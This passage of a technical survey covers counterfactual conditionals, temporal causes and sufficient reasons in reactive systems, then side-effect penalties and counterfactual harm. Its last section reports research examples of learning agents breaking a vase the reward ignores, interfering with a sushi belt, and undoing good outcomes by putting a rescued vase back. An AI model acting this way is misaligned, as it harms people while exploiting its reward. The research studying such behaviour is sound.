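This relation cannot rank every pair of traces. In the two-machine example, one alternative to the observed trace {a, b}{fail}^ω removes a and another removes b. Neither set of changes contains the other, so the two alternatives are neither tied nor ordered by closeness. Removing both inputs gives a trace that is further away than either alternative. Lewis assumed that any two worlds can be ranked, so his theory does not cover this relation.

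Counting changes would rank the two alternatives equally, but counts help little when there are infinitely many changes. For example, removing an input at every step and removing it at every second step both make infinitely many changes, although the second keeps more of the original trace.

### When no trace is closest

Suppose the input a arrives at every step, so the observed trace is {a}^ω, and A is the formula F G ¬a, "from some point on, never a". The trace {}^ω satisfies A. The trace {a}{}^ω also satisfies A and is closer to the observed trace, because it restores the first a. The trace {a}{a}{}^ω is closer still, and restoring one more a always gives a closer trace that satisfies A. Restoring every a gives the observed trace, which does not satisfy A.

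Lewis rejected the assumption that there are always closest worlds, which he called the "limit assumption". If a tool checked only whether *B* holds in all the closest traces, it would find none to check here, and every conditional about *a* stopping would come out true, including both "the system would have crashed" and "the system would not have crashed". Finkbeiner, Frenkel and colleagues (2024) describe the same problem for definitions of causes that rely on closest traces in *Synthesis of Temporal Causality*. An earlier solution, from 2022, used a coarser similarity relation that counts all the traces where *a* eventually stops as closest.

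Lewis's full definitions do not mention closest worlds. In terms of traces, and with "A-trace" for a trace that satisfies A, they are:

- Would (A □→ B): either there are no A-traces, or there is an A-trace V such that B holds in every A-trace at least as close as V.
- Might (A ◇→ B): there are A-traces, and for each A-trace V, B holds in some A-trace at least as close as V.

In the first definition, V is a threshold beyond which B always holds. For example, suppose a machine fails only if an a is missing in its first ten steps. Then "If a had eventually stopped for good, the machine would not have failed" is true. The threshold is the trace with ten a's and none afterwards, because every closer trace also begins with ten a's.

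An engineer could easily misread this result. The machine fails if a stops at step five, but that trace doesn't affect whether the conditional is true, because traces where a stops later are closer to what happened. The engineer can avoid the misunderstanding by asking about a stop at a particular step.

### Two more operators

Lewis's definitions give wrong results when the relation leaves some traces unranked. In the first of the two machines, only a causes failure. Removing a prevents the failure, but removing b, which is just as small a change, does not. The sentence "If a and b had not arrived together, the machine would not have failed" should therefore be false, but it should be true with "might" in place of "would".

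Lewis's definitions give the opposite answers. The "would" conditional holds because the trace without a can serve as the threshold, and the definition does not require checking the trace without b. The "might" conditional fails because the definition requires a trace at least as close as the one without b that avoids both the failure and the joint arrival, and none exists.

Finkbeiner and Siber add two operators that close this gap:

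- Universal Would: for every A-trace V, there is an A-trace at least as close as V that can serve as a threshold.
- Existential Might: there is an A-trace V such that, for every A-trace V′ at least as close as V, B holds in some A-trace at least as close as V′.

| Operator | "If a and b had not arrived together, the first machine ... not have failed" |
|---|---|
| Would | true |
| Universal Would | false |
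| Might | false |
| Existential Might | true |

If the relation ranks all traces, the new operators are equivalent to Lewis's.

Each of the four operators also has a minimal version, which rules out antecedents that require more change than necessary. The minimal version holds if the ordinary conditional holds and would not hold with any weaker antecedent. The observed elevator goes up at its first step and down at its second. "If it had gone up at both steps, it would have been at the top" is true but not minimal, because going up at the second step would have been enough. A weaker antecedent admits more traces, some of which may be closer to the observed one. Finkbeiner and Siber prove that minimality is equivalent to a condition that compares only traces, so checking it does not require a search through all possible antecedents.

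The minimal operators can express Halpern's 2015 definition of an actual cause for variables with two values. The construction adds switches for interventions and contingencies to the model's equations, and the similarity relation compares worlds only by their interventions. Contingencies therefore do not make a world less similar to the actual one, so the right conditional is "without the cause, the effect might have been absent." In Suzy's case, the bottle might have stayed whole without her throw, because Billy's miss can be held fixed as a contingency.

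### What it costs to check a conditional

Finkbeiner and Siber's logic combines these operators with quantified propositional temporal logic, an extension of LTL. They prove that a program can decide two problems, provided that formulas of the same temporal logic can describe both the system and the similarity relation:

- Satisfiability: is there a trace on which the formula holds?
- Trace checking: does the formula hold on a given trace that ends in a repeating loop?

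Both procedures translate the conditionals into the quantifiers "for all traces" and "there is a trace". Universal Would, for example, becomes "for all, there is, for all". To decide satisfiability, the program takes a system that can produce every possible trace and model-checks the statement that one of its traces satisfies the formula. This reduction matters because the hyperproperty logic used in the translation has decidable model checking but undecidable satisfiability.

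The worst-case complexity is non-elementary, meaning that no fixed tower of exponentials bounds it, and the tower grows with the number of switches between quantifiers. In the 2023 procedure, each further conditional in a formula adds switches, even if the conditionals are independent. Finkbeiner and Siber think a better encoding could avoid this. They suggest using LTL in practice, since efficient model checkers exist for HyperLTL, but they did not build a tool.

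### Distances measured in numbers

*Counterfactual Causality for Reachability and Safety based on Distance Functions* (Parreaux, Piribauer and Baier, 2023) makes checking much faster by limiting what causes and effects can be. The effect is that an execution reaches a set of states E, or that it never does, and the candidate cause is that it visits another set of states C. C is a cause if some executions avoid C and the closest of these all lack the effect. Closeness is measured as a number, as in Groce's work on program errors, so any two executions can be compared.

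In their example, a driver goes north on a highway with three exits into a town, A, B and C. She takes exit B, drives straight east, and meets a traffic jam on access road B at the far side. The distance between two routes is the number of steps at which their directions differ. The closest routes that avoid exit B take exit A or exit C and then go straight east, and both miss the jam. Taking exit B is therefore a cause of meeting the jam, even though a driver could also reach the jam from another exit by turning in the town.

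Checking a cause takes polynomial time for three distances:

- The prefix distance is smaller the longer two executions agree from the start.
- The Hamming distance counts the steps at which they differ.
- The Levenshtein distance counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one into the other.

For the Hamming distance, the algorithm deletes the states in C and gives each remaining state a weight of 1 if it differs from the observed execution at that step, and 0 otherwise. It then finds the lightest path to the effect E and the lightest path to any end state. C is a cause of reaching E if the first path is strictly heavier than the second.

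The choice of distance can change whether C counts as a cause. In one small system, two executions avoid C, and both leave the observed path at the first move, so they are equally close by the prefix distance. One of them still reaches the effect, so C is not a cause. By the Hamming distance, the execution without the effect is closer because its labels match the observed ones exactly, so C is a cause. Parreaux and colleagues leave open which distance suits which situation.

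Numeric distances also exclude alternatives that set inclusion keeps. If removing either one *a* or two *b*'s would have prevented a failure, the Hamming distance selects only the first remedy. Universal Would covers both, because neither set of changes contains the other.

Parreaux and colleagues also apply the idea to two-player games, comparing policies instead of executions. C is a cause of a policy's loss if the most similar policies that avoid C all win. Checking this takes polynomial time for one distance between policies, and for a second distance if the game has no cycles. Checking whether a proposed repair changes the policy no more than necessary is harder, and is coNP-complete for the second distance.

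### Conditionals inside requirements

The rule that the controller must do no worse than inaction now has a direct translation. If the similarity relation compares the weather and the gate, every execution must satisfy

(F town → (G ¬open □→ F town)) ∧ (F field → (G ¬open □→ F (field ∨ town)))

Unlike the HyperLTL version, the formula does not have to state that the weather stays the same, because a change in the weather would only move the trace further from the actual one. If the dam bursting is a matter of chance, "would" gives the strict version of the rule and "might" gives the lenient one. When traces are unranked, Universal Would and Existential Might are the safer choices.

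As with the HyperLTL version, the system model must include executions in which the controller stays idle. If it doesn't, and the controller opens the gate whenever it rains, the closest trace with the gate shut is one without rain. Nothing floods in that trace, so even the weak dam's controller seems to have done worse than if it had stayed idle. An engineer can forbid changes to the weather in the similarity relation, but then there is no trace with the gate shut left to compare, and the "would" conditional is trivially true.

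Finkbeiner and Siber (2025), in *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties*, allow conditionals anywhere inside a temporal formula and add an operator K for knowledge. An agent knows something if it holds on every trace that looks the same to the agent so far. In their example, a recruiter and an applicant simultaneously choose a job and a gender in each round, and the applicant gets an offer if the choices match. One requirement is

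G(¬offer → ⋁ K((α ∧ β) ◇→ offer))

where the large "or" ranges over pairs of the applicant's attributes. It means that whenever there is no offer, the applicant knows a specific combination that could have led to one.

If the applicant learns the recruiter's choice afterwards, she knows a combination that would have worked. If not, a woman who applied for an IT job cannot tell whether the recruiter wanted a woman in sales or in accounting, so she knows no such combination. Each agent can have its own similarity relation. If the applicant's relation excludes changes of gender, because she could not act on an explanation that involves one, the requirement becomes harder to meet.

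A weaker requirement is that the applicant know only that some combination would have worked. The published formula puts the "or" inside the antecedent, which seems to be a mistake. The applicant's real attributes then satisfy the antecedent, so the closest trace is the actual one, where there was no offer. Using the "or" to join whole conditionals inside the scope of K gives the intended meaning.

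Model checking this logic is decidable, but its complexity is non-elementary and grows with the nesting of knowledge operators and conditionals. In *An Information-Flow Perspective on Explainability Requirements*, Finkbeiner, Frenkel and Siber (2025) built a prototype for a related logic, in which the agent must know an outcome's cause, expressed as a temporal property of earlier actions. For the requirements they tested, the complexity is polynomial in the size of the system and exponential only in the size of the effect's formula.

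One test was a game of rock paper scissors in which players see only the result. A player who loses with rock knows that the opponent chose paper and that scissors would have won. A variant adds a fourth move, "well", which beats rock and scissors but loses to paper. There, a player who loses with rock can't tell whether the opponent chose paper or well, and so doesn't know which move would have won, so the requirement fails.

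The larger test was a Dutch auction, where the price falls until someone bids. A losing bidder should know which of her own actions caused the loss, such as not bidding earlier, but should never learn whether a particular rival placed a bid. Finkbeiner and colleagues compared three designs:

| What bidders see besides their own bids and results | Loser knows the cause | Rival's bids stay private |
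|---|---|---|
| Only whether the auction is open | no | yes |
| All bids | yes | no |
| A signal at the first bid | yes | yes, with three or more bidders |

With two bidders, the signal reveals the rival's bid to a bidder who has not bid. The prototype found this exception automatically, and checks with up to five bidders took at most 10.4 seconds each.

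## Causes as temporal properties, 2022 to 2026

In the Dutch auction, a losing bidder had to know which temporal property of her own actions caused her loss. Under most earlier definitions, including the one Coenen and colleagues use for violations of HyperLTL formulas, a cause is a set of events rather than a temporal property.

A finite set of events often cannot cause an effect that concerns an entire infinite execution. If an arbiter receives and grants a request at every step, removing finitely many requests does not prevent the effect G F grant (grants occur infinitely often). Removing infinitely many requests can prevent it, but no such set of removals is minimal.

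The formula G F request avoids this problem. It is false on exactly those traces where requests stop for good, and on those traces grants stop too.

Formulas also help when the set of events is finite. If two arsonists each drop a match, a tool that highlights both matches does not show whether one match would have been enough or both were needed. The formulas match₁ ∨ match₂ and match₁ ∧ match₂ distinguish these cases. Finkbeiner and colleagues make this criticism of tools that highlight events on a counterexample, and add that highlighting an event in the repeating loop of a trace does not show whether the event matters once or on every pass.

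### SAT, CF and MIN

*Temporal Causality in Reactive Systems* adapted Halpern and Pearl's conditions to temporal properties in 2022, and Finkbeiner and colleagues revised the result in 2024. In the present form, the effect E is a set of traces and the cause C is a set of input sequences. C is the cause of E on an observed trace π if it meets three conditions:

- **SAT:** The inputs of π belong to C, and every trace the system can produce from those inputs has the effect.
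- **CF:** For every input sequence outside C, the system has a trace that is at least as close to π and lacks the effect.
- **MIN:** No smaller set inside C meets SAT and CF.

Closeness is again defined by comparing sets of changed inputs. The 2022 version of CF used only the closest traces outside C, which do not always exist. The two versions agree if closest traces always exist and the inputs of π determine its outputs.

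SAT matters when a system can respond to the same inputs in several ways. Suppose the floodgate stays shut in the rain and the dam bursts, but it could also have held. The same inputs could have left the town dry, so SAT fails for every candidate cause and the flood has no cause among the inputs. An engineer who wants a different answer can model the dam's strength as an input.

Carelli and colleagues illustrate the conditions with a system that has one input, i, and one output, o. Once i has arrived twice within three consecutive steps, o stays on permanently. The observed trace is {i}{i, o}{o}^ω, and the effect is G F o, "o occurs infinitely often". The cause is i ∧ X i, "i arrives at the first two steps".

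SAT holds because the observed inputs satisfy this formula and o recurs. CF also holds. Any input sequence outside the cause lacks i at the first step or the second. If it lacks i at the first step, the trace {}{i}{}^ω is at least as close to π, because its inputs differ from π's only at that step, and o never comes on in it. If the sequence lacks i at the second step, the same is true of {i}{}^ω.

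Some sequences outside the cause still produce the effect. If i arrives at the first and third steps but not the second, o comes on at the third step and stays on. CF permits this because {i}{}^ω is closer to what happened and lacks the effect.

Other candidates fail because they are too weak or too strong:

| Candidate cause | SAT | CF | MIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| i at the first step | yes | yes | no |
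| i at the first two steps | yes | yes | yes |
| i at the first two steps but not the third | yes | no | not applicable |
| i twice within three steps, at any time | yes | yes | no |

The third candidate excludes the trace in which i arrives at each of the first three steps. Only that trace and π itself are at least as close to π as that trace is, and both have the effect, so CF fails. The first and last candidates fail MIN because "i at the first two steps" is a stronger property that also meets SAT and CF.

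The same effect in the same system can have a different cause on another trace. If i arrives at every step, the trace is {i}{i, o}^ω. Removing finitely many arrivals leaves others close together, so no finite set of events is responsible. The cause is then

F(i ∧ X(i ∨ X i))

which means that, at some time, i arrives twice within three steps. A formula can therefore describe a finite set of events where there is one and a pattern where there is not.

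These conditions do not hold any outputs fixed, so if Suzy and Billy both throw, the cause of the bottle's shattering is "Suzy or Billy throws". Replacing the system with the counterfactual automaton and its output resets narrows the cause to "Suzy throws". The tools described below offer this as an option.

### Checking a proposed cause

A model checker for HyperLTL can decide whether a proposed formula C is the cause. Assume that the system accepts every input sequence and responds to each in only one way. SAT then requires checking only the observed trace. Let closer(π″, π′) mean that π″ is at least as close to the observed trace as π′:

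G ⋀ᵢ ((i_observed ↮ i_π″) → (i_observed ↮ i_π′))

The large "and" ranges over the inputs. CF becomes

∀π′ ∃π″. ¬C_π′ → (closer(π″, π′) ∧ ¬E_π″)

MIN seems harder, because it mentions all smaller sets of input sequences and HyperLTL can quantify only over traces. But suppose that C contains a sequence for which some trace at least as close lacks the effect. One could then remove from C everything at least as far away as that trace, and CF would still hold. Once SAT and CF hold, MIN is therefore equivalent to

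∀π′ ∀π″. (C_π′ ∧ closer(π″, π′)) → E_π″

In words, if a trace satisfies the cause, then it and every trace at least as close have the effect.

Finkbeiner and colleagues give an example where this condition rules out a plausible candidate. A system with inputs x and y outputs e if y arrives at the first step or if x ever arrives. In the observed trace {x, e}^ω, x arrives at every step and y never does. The effect is F e, meaning "e eventually occurs".

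The cause is F x. The formula y ∨ F x describes every input sequence that produces e, but it is not the cause, because it also admits the trace {y, e}{}^ω, where y arrives once and x never does. The empty trace {}^ω is closer to the observed one, because it does not add y, and it lacks the effect. The stronger formula G x fails CF, since removing only the first x would still leave e at later steps.

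CF takes the most computation to check because it switches from "for all" to "there is". The original check also used a more complicated similarity relation, which guarantees closest traces by adding a condition for each input. In 2023, Raven Beutner and colleagues replaced that relation in their tool, CATS, with the simpler one and a test for whether closest traces exist. Their method is faster but cannot check causes such as G F request in the arbiter example, where there is no closest trace.

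### From sketches to synthesis

Checking helps only if someone has already guessed the cause. CATS can also search for a cause if the user supplies a sketch, a temporal formula with holes. It tries filling the holes with formulas that have no temporal operators until it finds a cause.

This search is guaranteed to succeed only if a cause exists and the effect's only temporal operator is X ("at the next step"). In that case, an effect with n X operators has a cause with at most n, so a suitable sketch is always available. For an effect such as "o recurs forever", the user has to guess the temporal pattern.

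The 2024 paper by Finkbeiner and colleagues removed this limitation. Its central result follows from the reformulated conditions. CF means that C contains every input sequence for which all traces at least as close have the effect, and MIN means that it contains no others. The cause is therefore

C = {ρ : every system trace at least as close to π as ρ has the effect}

One can picture this as the largest region around the observed trace in which every trace has the effect. If a trace is in the region, so is every trace closer to the observed one. A trace further out may also have the effect, but it is excluded if any closer trace lacks it.

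It follows that an outcome never has more than one cause. A single property combines all the relevant events, so "a and b" is one cause. Halpern uses the word differently, and under his definition an outcome can have several causes.

The algorithm constructs the cause using Büchi automata, which are finite automata that accept an infinite sequence if they can visit an accepting state infinitely often while reading it. It works with the observed trace, a far trace and a close trace at the same time.

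1. It builds an automaton that accepts the three traces if the close one is at least as close to the observed trace as the far one.
2. It complements the automaton for the effect and combines the two automata, so that the close trace must lack the effect.
3. It combines the result with the system, so that the close trace must be one that the system can produce.
4. It erases the close trace. The automaton now accepts a pair of observed and far traces if some suitable close trace exists.
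5. It complements this automaton, which then accepts a pair only if no such close trace exists.
6. It inserts the observed trace, leaving an automaton that reads only the inputs of the far trace. This automaton accepts exactly the cause.

For the system that needs two arrivals of i, the automaton in step 4 accepts all sequences that lack i at the first or second step. Its complement is i ∧ X i. If the final automaton accepts nothing, there is no cause, which happens only when SAT fails.

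The observed trace must consist of a finite beginning followed by a repeating loop, and the effect must be a regular trace property. The cause is then also regular, but LTL cannot always express it. Frenkel and Rutman Moshe describe a system that ignores its input at every second step. For the output to stay on forever, the input must be on at every odd-numbered step and can take any value at the others. No LTL formula can express this condition, though a small automaton can.

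### What the tools computed

Finkbeiner and colleagues built a prototype called CORP. In one set of tests, several clients sent requests to an arbiter at every step. Some arbiters gave grants regardless of requests, some always favoured one client, and some worked correctly. The table compares the simple similarity relation with the complicated one. The state counts in the last column are for the simple relation.

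| Arbiter | States in the system | Effect | Cause | Time, complicated relation | Time, simple relation | States in the cause automaton |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores requests, 4 clients | 4 | F g₀ | true | over 60 s | 0.11 s | 1 |
| Favours one client, 4 clients | 6 | G ¬g₀ | G r_favoured | over 60 s | 0.11 s | 1 |
| Correct, 2 clients | 4 | G F g₀ | G F r₀ | 0.11 s | 0.11 s | 4 |
| Correct, 3 clients | 11 | G F g₀ | G F r₀ | 2.04 s | 0.16 s | 24 |
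| Correct, 4 clients | 46 | G F g₀ | G F r₀ | over 60 s | 33.22 s | 214 |

The cause "true" means that no change to the inputs would have prevented the grant. This is useful to know because a trace full of requests and grants makes the grants look dependent on the requests.

The last row shows a practical weakness. The tool returned an automaton with 214 states, although two are enough to express G F r₀. An engineer would have to work out the formula by hand, as the researchers did for the formulas in the table. The researchers suggest that methods for minimising automata could help.

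CORP also explained faults in circuits that a neural network had designed from specifications. One specification required output o₄ to recur for ever exactly when input i₂ stays on until i₀ arrives. In the counterexample, o₄ recurred although i₂ had gone off too early. The tool found the cause

¬i₀ ∧ X(¬i₀ ∧ ¬i₂ ∧ X i₀)

This lists four input values in the first three steps, and changing any one of them repairs the trace. For example, turning i₂ on at the second step keeps it on until i₀ arrives at the third. The causes in these tests had between 2 and 60 states. The tool was usually slow when large effects were combined with larger systems and longer counterexamples, but large effects alone did not slow it.

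CORP can also check a candidate cause, by constructing the correct cause and testing whether the two are equivalent, and it does this faster than CATS. It took 0.11 seconds on each of six benchmarks from the CATS paper, while CATS took between 0.72 and 22.84 seconds. Most of the 0.11 seconds is probably startup time, since so many of CORP's runs took exactly that long. On random systems with 10 to 1,000 states, CATS timed out on traces only slightly longer than two steps, while CORP also handled traces of length ten.

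### Causes and inaction

In the floodgate example, the observed trace {rain, open}{field}^ω is the same with either dam, but its temporal cause differs. Suppose only the inputs at the first step matter, and let the effect be that the field or the town floods. The cause is "open" if the dam is strong. If the dam is weak, the cause is "rain or open", because rain with the gate shut would have flooded the town.

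Every input sequence in the cause produces the effect. Rain with the gate shut is one of the sequences in the weak dam's cause, so doing nothing would also have led to a flood. With the strong dam, that sequence is not part of the cause, and doing nothing would have avoided the flood.

This test can be misleading if the controller acts several times. The sequence without any of its actions may lie outside the cause even if skipping all of them would not have prevented the effect, because skipping only some of them would have. An engineer who only wants to compare the outcome with inaction can run the model once with the controller idle. The cause is more useful for finding which of the controller's actions the outcome depended on.

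### Effects and causes of the same kind

People generally expect a cause to come before its effect. For formulas whose only temporal operator is X, the bound on the number of operators guarantees that the cause comes no later than the effect. Carelli and colleagues point out that properties of whole executions cannot be ordered in this way, since "a recurs for ever" does not happen before or after "b recurs for ever". They ask instead whether the cause belongs to the same class of properties as the effect.

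The classes come from a hierarchy that Zohar Manna and Amir Pnueli published in 1990:

| Class | Typical formula | Meaning | Is the cause always in the same class? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | G p | p always holds | yes |
| Guarantee | F p | p holds at some time | yes |
| Obligation | G p ∨ F q | a logical combination of safety and guarantee properties | no |
| Recurrence | G F p | p holds infinitely often | yes |
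| Persistence | F G p | p holds from some time on | no |
| Reactivity | G F p ∨ F G q | any regular property | yes |

The result for reactivity is from 2024, and Carelli and colleagues proved the others using topology. An input sequence belongs to the cause if all traces at least as close have the effect, so they had to determine for which classes this condition always gives a cause in the same class as the effect.

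A guarantee property is one that a finite prefix of a trace can establish. If an input sequence belongs to the cause of a guarantee effect, each of the closer traces has a finite prefix that establishes the effect. Each step has only finitely many possible inputs and outputs, so all these traces establish the effect by some common step. A finite prefix of the input sequence is therefore enough to show that the sequence belongs to the cause.

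If the effect is a safety property, then for every sequence outside the cause, some closer trace violates the effect after finitely many steps, and those steps are enough to exclude the sequence. A recurrence effect is equivalent to an infinite list of guarantee properties: p holds at least once, at least twice, and so on. All closer traces satisfy the whole list exactly when they all satisfy each item, so the result for guarantee properties carries over.

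Persistence breaks the pattern because each closer trace may settle down at a different time, with no step by which all have done so. The counterexample is a system that allows every sequence of a single input a. In the observed trace, a holds at every step, and the effect is

G a ∨ F(¬a ∧ X a)

This means that a either always holds or returns after a gap. The effect is absent only if a holds for some number of steps, possibly none, and then never again.

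The cause is G F a, which means that a holds infinitely often. If a trace satisfies G F a, so does every closer trace. Each of these closer traces has the effect, because a either always holds or returns after a gap. If a instead stops holding for good at some step, filling in all the earlier gaps gives a closer trace that lacks the effect. The effect is an obligation property, and so also a persistence property, but G F a is neither.

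These results hold for the simple similarity relation and for any other similarity relation that meets three technical conditions. They are most useful for explaining ordinary counterexamples. A violation of a safety requirement is a guarantee effect, such as "the system eventually fails", so a finite stretch of inputs is always enough to show that the violation's cause is present.

### How large a cause can become

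The algorithm complements automata twice, and each time the number of states can grow exponentially. Carelli and colleagues show that much of this growth is unavoidable. For a system with n states, the largest cause automata grow roughly as follows:

- 2ⁿ for safety and guarantee effects
- 3ⁿ for recurrence effects
- 2^(n log n) for persistence and reactivity effects

The upper and lower bounds match in the size of the system. The lower-bound proofs reduce complementing an automaton to finding a cause. The reduction uses a system that simulates the automaton, with additional inputs to choose among its possible runs. A word belongs to the cause only if every run rejects it, so an automaton for the cause also solves the complementation problem, which can require exponentially many states.

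The growth is doubly exponential in the size of the effect, even for safety and guarantee effects. The proof uses an effect of size proportional to n whose cause is essentially that the input contains every binary word of length n. An automaton reading the input must track which words have already appeared. For n = 5 there are 32 words, and the automaton needs a different state for each of the roughly 600 million sets of 16 words that could have appeared so far.

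Such effects are artificial, and specifications are usually much smaller than systems, so exponential growth with the size of the system is the greater concern in practice. But on CORP's random systems, the number of states had almost no effect on the running time.

### What would have been enough

Frenkel and Rutman Moshe ask instead which of the observed inputs would have been enough for the effect, whatever the other inputs had been. Their definition of a sufficient reason comes from research on explaining the outputs of neural networks. A sufficient reason is a set R of input events such that every system trace that agrees with the observed one on R has the effect. It is minimal if no proper subset of R is also a sufficient reason.

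One example is a biased arbiter in which any request by user 1 permanently shuts out user 2. The observed trace is {r₁, r₂, g₁}^ω. User 1's request at the first step is the minimal sufficient reason that user 2 never gets a grant. With that request fixed, no change to the other inputs can get user 2 a grant.

Other effects have several minimal sufficient reasons or none. If the effect is that user 1 gets at least one grant, each of user 1's requests is a minimal sufficient reason by itself, because the arbiter grants them all. If the effect is that user 1 gets infinitely many grants, any infinite set of user 1's requests is sufficient and remains sufficient when one request is removed, so there is no minimal set. When minimal sets exist, at least one has a finite beginning followed by a repeating pattern, so a tool can find and display an infinite reason such as "r₀ at every second step".

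A temporal sufficient reason is a property of the inputs that the observed trace satisfies and that guarantees the effect. The minimal reason is the weakest such property, the one that constrains the inputs least. Using temporal properties ensures that a minimal reason always exists, as it does for causes, and this reason is unique. For user 1's recurring grants, it is G F r₁.

This weakest property contains every input sequence that leads to the effect, so it depends on the system but not on the observed trace. The system that needs two arrivals of i shows the difference:

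| Observed trace | Cause of "o recurs for ever" | Minimal temporal sufficient reason |
|---|---|---|
| {i}{i, o}{o}^ω | i ∧ X i | F(i ∧ X(i ∨ X i)) |
| {i}{i, o}^ω | F(i ∧ X(i ∨ X i)) | F(i ∧ X(i ∨ X i)) |

The cause describes what the effect depended on in one execution, while the sufficient reason describes everything that would produce the effect. The sufficient reason therefore helps an engineer who wants to repair the system for all inputs. In the system with inputs x and y, the sufficient reason is y ∨ F x, which MIN rules out as a cause.

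Sufficient reasons are also easier to compute. Once the observed trace and the proposed reason are fixed, checking the reason requires only one "for all traces" quantifier, as in ordinary LTL model checking. Frenkel and Rutman Moshe prove that this check is PSPACE-complete for both event sets and temporal properties, so polynomial memory is enough. For minimal event sets, they prove only that checking is PSPACE-hard, and their method for finding one can take time triply exponential in the size of the effect's formula.

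Finding the minimal temporal reason takes only exponential time. The algorithm combines the system with an automaton for the effect and erases the outputs, so it doesn't need the computationally intensive complementations used in cause synthesis. In six tests, the researchers' prototype took about 12 milliseconds, compared with 72 to 81 for CORP. The systems and effects were written into the test code, and the two tools answer different questions, so the times are weak evidence of which tool is better.

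The prototype accepted all seven proposed formulas as sufficient reasons, while CATS rejected two of them as causes. One of the two was F r₁ for a "spurious" arbiter, which issues grants regardless of requests. If a grant comes anyway, any property of the observed inputs is sufficient for it, even an unrelated one. Only the minimal reason, "true", shows that the requests did not matter.

Frenkel and Rutman Moshe also define contrastive explanations, which are traces without the effect. A contrastive explanation is minimal if no other one changes only some of the inputs that it changes. It resembles the closest passing run in Groce's work on program errors. When the effect is that user 1 gets at least one grant, the minimal contrastive explanation is {r₂, g₂}^ω, because avoiding the effect requires removing every request by user 1. Checking a proposed minimal explanation is again PSPACE-complete.

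Every minimal contrastive explanation changes at least one event in each minimal sufficient reason. Earlier research found a full duality between the two kinds of explanation for neural networks, but the researchers argue that for reactive systems one cannot derive either kind directly from the other. A minimal contrastive explanation may not exist. For example, if user 1's grants recur forever, preventing this means stopping the requests at some point, but stopping them one request later is always a smaller change.

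## Defining harm against a default or against inaction, 2018 to 2026

The floodgate examples rely on the assumption that inaction means leaving the gate shut, and they don't specify how much worse one flood is than another. Research on the side effects of AI agents examines how to define inaction, and work on harm addresses how to compare the outcomes.

### Three baselines

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, studied agents that learn from rewards. If an agent earns a reward for carrying a box across a room, it may break a vase on the way because the reward does not mention vases. The proposed remedy gives the agent

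reward − β × d(present state, baseline state)

where d measures how far the world has moved from the baseline and β sets the weight of the penalty. There are three common baselines:

- **Starting state:** the world as it was when the agent began.
- **Inaction:** the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted.
- **Stepwise inaction:** the world as it would become if the agent did nothing from the present step onward, whatever it did before.

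The starting state is a poor baseline when other people also change things. In one test, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so the penalty for departing from the starting state leads the agent to take the dish off the belt, although it could reach its own goal just as quickly without doing so. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference.

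The inaction baseline avoids interference, because the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway. But it can cause offsetting, where an agent undoes its own good effects. Suppose a vase is about to fall off the belt and the agent earns a reward for rescuing it. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. The agent therefore collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt.

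Under stepwise inaction, the rescued vase is part of the baseline, so the agent can leave it alone. But this baseline can miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and its eventual fall is then part of the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare what follows the action with what follows doing nothing, assuming the agent stays idle afterwards in both cases.

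Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, describe a harder case, in which a self-driving car entering a curve will crash if it does nothing. A rule that required only that the car do no worse than inaction would permit anything less bad than a crash. Some offsetting is also desirable, such as when a robot leaving to get groceries closes the door it opened. Naiff and Goel suggest comparing a plan of several steps with inaction over the same steps, although this allows unwanted offsetting within that period and misses effects after it.

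"Doing nothing" can mean more than one thing. Krakovna and colleagues use an action that has the same effect as switching the agent off for one step, whereas Armstrong and Levinstein proposed in 2017 to imagine that nobody had ever switched it on. The two baselines could differ for the floodgate, because without an automatic controller the town might have employed someone to open the gate.

These penalties also measure change, not whether anyone is worse off. The simplest version of d measures how hard it is to return to the baseline, so breaking one vase counts the same as breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues prefer the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states, which distinguishes the two.

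### Counterfactual harm

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, use a utility function U, which gives a number for how well off the affected person is. Suppose an agent takes action a in circumstances x, with outcome y. Compared with a default action ā, the harm is

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(y\* | a, x, y) × max(0, U(ā, x, y\*) − U(a, x, y))

where the sum covers every outcome y\* that the default action might have had. The probabilities take account of what actually happened. The analyst uses the observed outcome to infer the hidden factors, such as a patient's allergies, and then changes only the action.

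For the floodgate, let a flooded field have utility −1, a flooded town −100 and no flood 0, with "gate shut" as the default. If the dam is strong, opening the gate does harm of 0 − (−1) = 1. If the dam is weak and would certainly have burst, opening the gate does no harm and has a benefit of 99. The utilities allow the two floods to be weighed against each other, which separate checks for each flood could not do.

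Benefit has the same formula with the two utilities swapped. For any two numbers u and v,

max(0, u − v) − max(0, v − u) = u − v

Averaging this over all circumstances and outcomes gives

average utility of a − average utility of ā = expected benefit − expected harm

The average effect of an action is therefore its benefit minus its harm, and two actions can have the same average effect but different harms. Richens and colleagues give the example of a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom survive anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%, so both treatments have a survival rate of 80%.

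In their model, each patient may have any of three independent traits. Half of patients are robust and would survive untreated, 40% are resistant to Treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to Treatment 2.

| Share of patients who | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| survive with or without treatment | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| survive only because of the treatment (benefit) | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| die only because of the treatment (harm) | 0 | 0.1 |
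| die with or without treatment | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The average effect is 0.3 for both treatments, but only Treatment 2 does harm, to patients who are both robust and allergic.

The figure of 0.1 depends on robustness and allergy being independent. If no robust patient were allergic, the harm would be 0, and if every allergic patient were robust, it would be 0.2. A clinical trial would find the same survival rates in all three cases, because nobody can observe one patient both with and without treatment. A Markov decision process has the same limitation, because it does not specify which outcomes different actions would have in the same circumstances. It is enough for comparing an action's average result with that of inaction, but calculating harm requires a structural causal model.

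To make an agent avoid harm, Richens and colleagues replace its objective U with U − λh, where λ is the agent's "harm aversion". Treatment 1 then scores 0.8 and Treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so the agent prefers Treatment 1 whenever λ is positive.

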